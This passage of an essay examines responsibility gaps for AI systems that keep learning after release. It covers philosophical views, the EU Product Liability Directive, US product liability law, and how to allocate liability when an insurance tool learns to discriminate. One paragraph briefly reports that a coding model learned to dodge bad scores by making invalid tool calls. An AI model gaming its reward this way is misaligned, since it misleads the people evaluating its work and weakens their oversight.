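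In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener rejects premise 1 instead. He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death has nothing to do with him. The parents can demand that he explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it. On this view, people have to answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they fulfilled that duty. When a self-driving lorry kills somebody, the software engineers, the testers, the compliance staff and the user may all have had such a duty. The problem would then be too many responsible people, each able to refer the parents to the next. Most philosophers don't recognise this kind of responsibility, and Kiener says his argument for it isn't conclusive. It also provides only an explanation or apology, while the parents may need money too.

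People can also accept responsibility voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang recommend that people involved with medical AI whose workings nobody can explain take on some responsibility even for things that are not strictly their fault. A hospital might announce in advance that it will answer for its model's mistakes. Such a commitment is useful, but a company facing large claims has little reason to make one unless the law requires it or its customers demand it.

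Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Matthias describes only one of four responsibility gaps, the gap in culpability. There can also be a gap in moral accountability, as when a doctor can't explain a diagnosis to her patient, or in public accountability, as when a government agency relies on a private company's software. The fourth gap, in active responsibility, arises if engineers and managers don't see preventing harm as part of their job. A company can do something about the last three even if it can't predict what its system will learn. Long before machines could learn, large organisations produced harms that no individual controlled.

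Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the reasoning. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, there is still no gap, because it is a mistake to demand a culprit. This may be true of blame, but an injured child still has medical bills, and someone has to pay them even if nobody is to blame.

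Others accept the gap but doubt that it matters. Simpson and Müller compare learning systems to bridges, which occasionally collapse although everyone took reasonable care. If the risk is as low as the technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it, they see no moral problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers would then largely decide how much risk is acceptable. They note that courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying entirely on the profession's own opinion of what is reasonable. Peter Königs also holds that gaps exist without being a problem. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that a gap that isn't a problem makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne's argument is about what the words mean, and it doesn't help a regulator decide which gaps to close first.

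Danaher even welcomes some gaps in responsibility. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator will wrong somebody whatever she does, and may carry the guilt for years. Leaving the choice to a machine could spare her some of that guilt, provided people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the outcome. Danaher makes this claim only for some tragic choices, so it doesn't excuse the elevator's mistake or a credit model that misjudges borrowers, because neither error arose from a painful moral conflict.

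### How much can a developer know at different speeds of learning?

Premise 2 is mostly false for the lender's monthly refit. Nobody could have predicted in January that the weight on missed payments would fall to 0.5. But before releasing the new version, the lender has the new weights and the loans that produced them, and it can list every applicant whom the two versions treat differently. It doesn't need to predict what the model will learn if it can see the result before anyone is affected. The premise may still hold for rare faults, which this comparison can miss.

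At Composer's pace of one update every five hours, the premise is more plausible. Cursor's engineers can't study everything the model has learned before users meet it, so they may not know about a new fault on the day it appears. This excuse weakens over time as faults become known. When Composer first learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls, the trick may have been hard to foresee. But Cursor described it publicly in March 2026, so a competitor whose model learns it today can't fairly call it unforeseeable. Cursor also chose the pace of updates, so if five hours is too short for an adequate check, that is a result of its own decision.

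The premise is strongest for systems that learn separately from each user. Suppose 10,000 people have copies of an assistant that learn every night on their own laptops. The developer knows how to test a copy but never sees the data, which comes from users who don't know how to test the result. This is the split between expertise and control that Wilf-Townsend warned about. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) similarly proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, one about knowledge and one about control.

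Even then, the developer decides what can change. It can restrict updates to a small set of added weights, run a standard test on the laptop before switching to the new version, and give the user a button that restores the original. A developer that ships without such measures has given up control it could have kept. The remaining gap covers only faults that reasonable limits and tests would not have stopped. That gap may be real, but it is still hypothetical for general-purpose assistants.

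### Control in the European directive

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), an injured person can win compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. They have to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to a recital in the text published as Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*, software is a product even when a company supplies it over the internet, and AI providers count as manufacturers.

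The directive uses "control" in a much broader sense than Matthias does. A manufacturer has control if it changes the product or consents to somebody else changing it. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through another company. This holds even if the manufacturer can't predict what the product will do and has never sent an update.

Suppose the robot dog's manufacturer can send it updates over the internet. The directive covers injuries like the child's. When the court judges whether the dog was defective, it must consider the effect of the dog's ability to keep learning after sale. Under the directive's recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The directive treats unpredictability, which Matthias considers a reason to excuse the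 manufacturer, as a feature that the manufacturer chose.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, but not if the defect comes from software within their control. If the dog's manufacturer controls the software that caused the defect, it can't use this defence, even though when it left the factory, the dog could only walk. The parents could also argue that the defect was the lack of a speed limit in the learning procedure, which was there from the first day.

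Freezing the model does not remove liability. The defence is also unavailable if the product is defective because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe, provided the product is within the manufacturer's control. A company that leaves a medical model unchanged while the patient population changes could be liable for failing to update it. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. A manufacturer might try to avoid liability by giving up its ability to send updates, but then it couldn't repair dangerous faults, and its original design would still have to be safe.

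A company also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough. The state of knowledge can be judged over the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that can still send updates may have to keep up with research. Philosophers have discussed the example of a galloping robot dog since 2004, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have thought of the risk.

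### Evidence, limits and dates

The parents in this example don't know what the dog learned or when. If they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the dog was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the dog didn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

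A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, so one that kept no record of the dog's updates would have little to hand over. But the court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the parents show that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, but it would struggle to do so without the old checkpoint and the training logs. The directive therefore gives companies a reason to keep the lineage records that engineers need to trace a fault.

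The European Union directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data. It excludes property and data used for professional purposes, and it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Neither the executive who missed her meeting while stuck on the 34th floor nor the borrower whom the lender's assistant misled about a $400 fee could claim under it. They would have to rely on other law, such as contract or negligence.

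The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the old directive covered only products released before that date, so neither covered products released on the day itself. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December". A robot dog sold in 2025 normally stays under the old rules, even if it learns to gallop in 2027. However, the recitals treat a product that continual learning has substantially modified as newly made available when the change takes place, which might bring some older systems under the new rules. Unless other safety law sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases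 the danger.

Each member state must have its own law in place by 9 December 2026. A court generally can't apply a directive directly against a private company, so a person injured in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for the new protection or rely on the old law. National laws may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this. For example, countries may, under certain conditions, exclude the defence based on the state of knowledge. A person injured by the same robot dog could therefore receive compensation in one country but not in another.

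### The position in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from the states, and Congress has passed no general statute on liability for AI. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as physical goods but allows courts to include other things that people buy and use similarly. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to proceed. She had sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court decided the question.

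Many American courts judge a product's design as of the time of sale and require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. For the robot dog, the alternative could be a version with a speed limit. Many states also require manufacturers to warn customers about dangers discovered later, but a duty to repair or update products already sold is much less common. The United States therefore has no settled rule like the European directive's on how a company's ability to send updates affects its liability.

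An American plaintiff can demand extensive documents from the company once a case begins. Juries may sometimes infer a defect from the accident itself, but courts don't generally presume one just because a technology is complicated. If the plaintiff claims negligence instead, the company can argue that it could not have foreseen what its system learned. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the legal scholar Ryan Calo warned in 2015 that traditional assumptions about foreseeability may not fit systems that behave unpredictably. The responsibility gap is therefore more likely to hinder compensation in practice in the United States.

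### An insurance tool that learns to discriminate

Wilf-Townsend describes a case in which a developer builds a general-purpose model and takes effective precautions against racial discrimination. A software company then adapts the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the adapted model, which keeps learning from him, and unintentionally causes it to discriminate illegally against clients.

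Suppose this happens because the agent often raises the tool's quotes for two districts where paperwork tends to take longer, and the tool learns to charge more there. Most people in these districts belong to an ethnic minority, but the agent never mentions race, so a filter for offensive language would find nothing. The agent is both the deployer and the user if he runs his own office, but if he works for an insurance company, the company is the deployer and he is only the user.

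| | What they could have known | How they could have prevented it | What they can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | That further training can undo safeguards | Limits on what vendors may change | The general model, but not the agent's copy |
| Vendor | How each copy treats similar applicants | Tests that block a bad update | The agent's copy, by restoring a checkpoint |
| Insurance company | Whether prices differ between groups across its agents | Human review of unusual quotes | Past decisions, by offering refunds or new quotes |
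| Agent | That he was raising quotes in two districts | Giving reasons for his corrections | Very little, beyond ceasing to use the tool |

The agent would find it hard to detect the problem from his own work. Suppose that in one month the tool rejects 8 of his 40 applicants from the two districts and 16 of his 160 others. The rejection rates are 20 and 10 per cent, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about one month in twelve. The vendor can run a much clearer test by taking 2,000 old applications, changing only the district, and seeing how often the decision changes. Some differences may be justified, for example if one district floods more often, so somebody who knows insurance has to examine the results.

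The Product Liability Directive would not help the clients, because a higher price or a refusal is not an injury or damage to property. They would have to rely on discrimination law, which mostly applies to whoever provides the insurance. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination in services even when it is unintentional. In the United States, the main federal law on racial discrimination in contracts requires intent, which would be hard to prove here. Some states go further, including Colorado, where a 2021 law prohibits insurers from using algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race and requires them to show regulators how they check for this. In 2022 the European Commission proposed making it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

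### What each liability rule would encourage

Suppose the vendor can test the agent's copy for $50 a month, the agent would have to pay a consultant $2,000 for the same test, and the expected harm to clients without a test is $500 a month. If the law makes only the agent liable, he will save money by skipping the test and paying for the harm, even though the vendor could have prevented it for $50. He could insist on testing in the contract, but only if he knows about the risk and has enough bargaining power. If the vendor is liable, it will run the test.

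Holding the original developer liable for everything would encourage it to make its safeguards harder to remove. But the developer can't see what thousands of agents teach their copies, so it might forbid customers from using its model for insurance, or forbid any learning after release. Clients would then avoid the risk of learning but lose its benefits.

Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This rewards testing and avoids punishing a careful company for bad luck. But clients get nothing if the vendor's careful tests missed the problem, and courts would have to decide what reasonable care means for a model that changes every night. Under a strict rule, the vendor would have to compensate those clients even if it had been careful. This would also give it a reason to freeze its model if the expected claims exceed the value of further learning.

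The law can also let a client claim the full amount from any of the liable parties, who then divide the cost among themselves. The European directive does this for the harms it covers, and companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the injured person. The client doesn't need to find out which company caused the fault. Each company has a reason to keep records, since it may need them to recover the others' shares. But a small agency could have to pay the full amount if the vendor goes bankrupt.

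Liability rules also have limits. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that they don't cover risky behaviour that happens to cause no provable harm, and that a rich company may be able to treat damages as an ordinary expense. The clients in this example may also never learn that other people got lower quotes, in which case nobody will sue. Regular tests and inspections are therefore necessary even if the liability rule is well designed.

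The vendor should bear most of the cost in this case, because it chose to let the tool learn from agents and can test and restore each copy most cheaply. The developer should tell vendors which safeguards further training is likely to weaken, and supply tests for those safeguards. The insurance company should compare prices between groups, give clients a way to complain, and correct past decisions. The agent should report odd results and explain his corrections, but he shouldn't have to understand how the model learns. If he deliberately taught the model to discriminate, he should be liable himself, and Wilf-Townsend thinks the argument for this is strong.

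This division would need to change if the tool learned on the agent's own laptop. The vendor could no longer restore an old checkpoint remotely unless it had built in a way to, and close monitoring of every copy could expose clients' private information. The vendor could instead send its 2,000 test applications to the laptop each month and receive only the tool's decisions. If the agent switched this test off after a clear warning, he should bear more of the liability.
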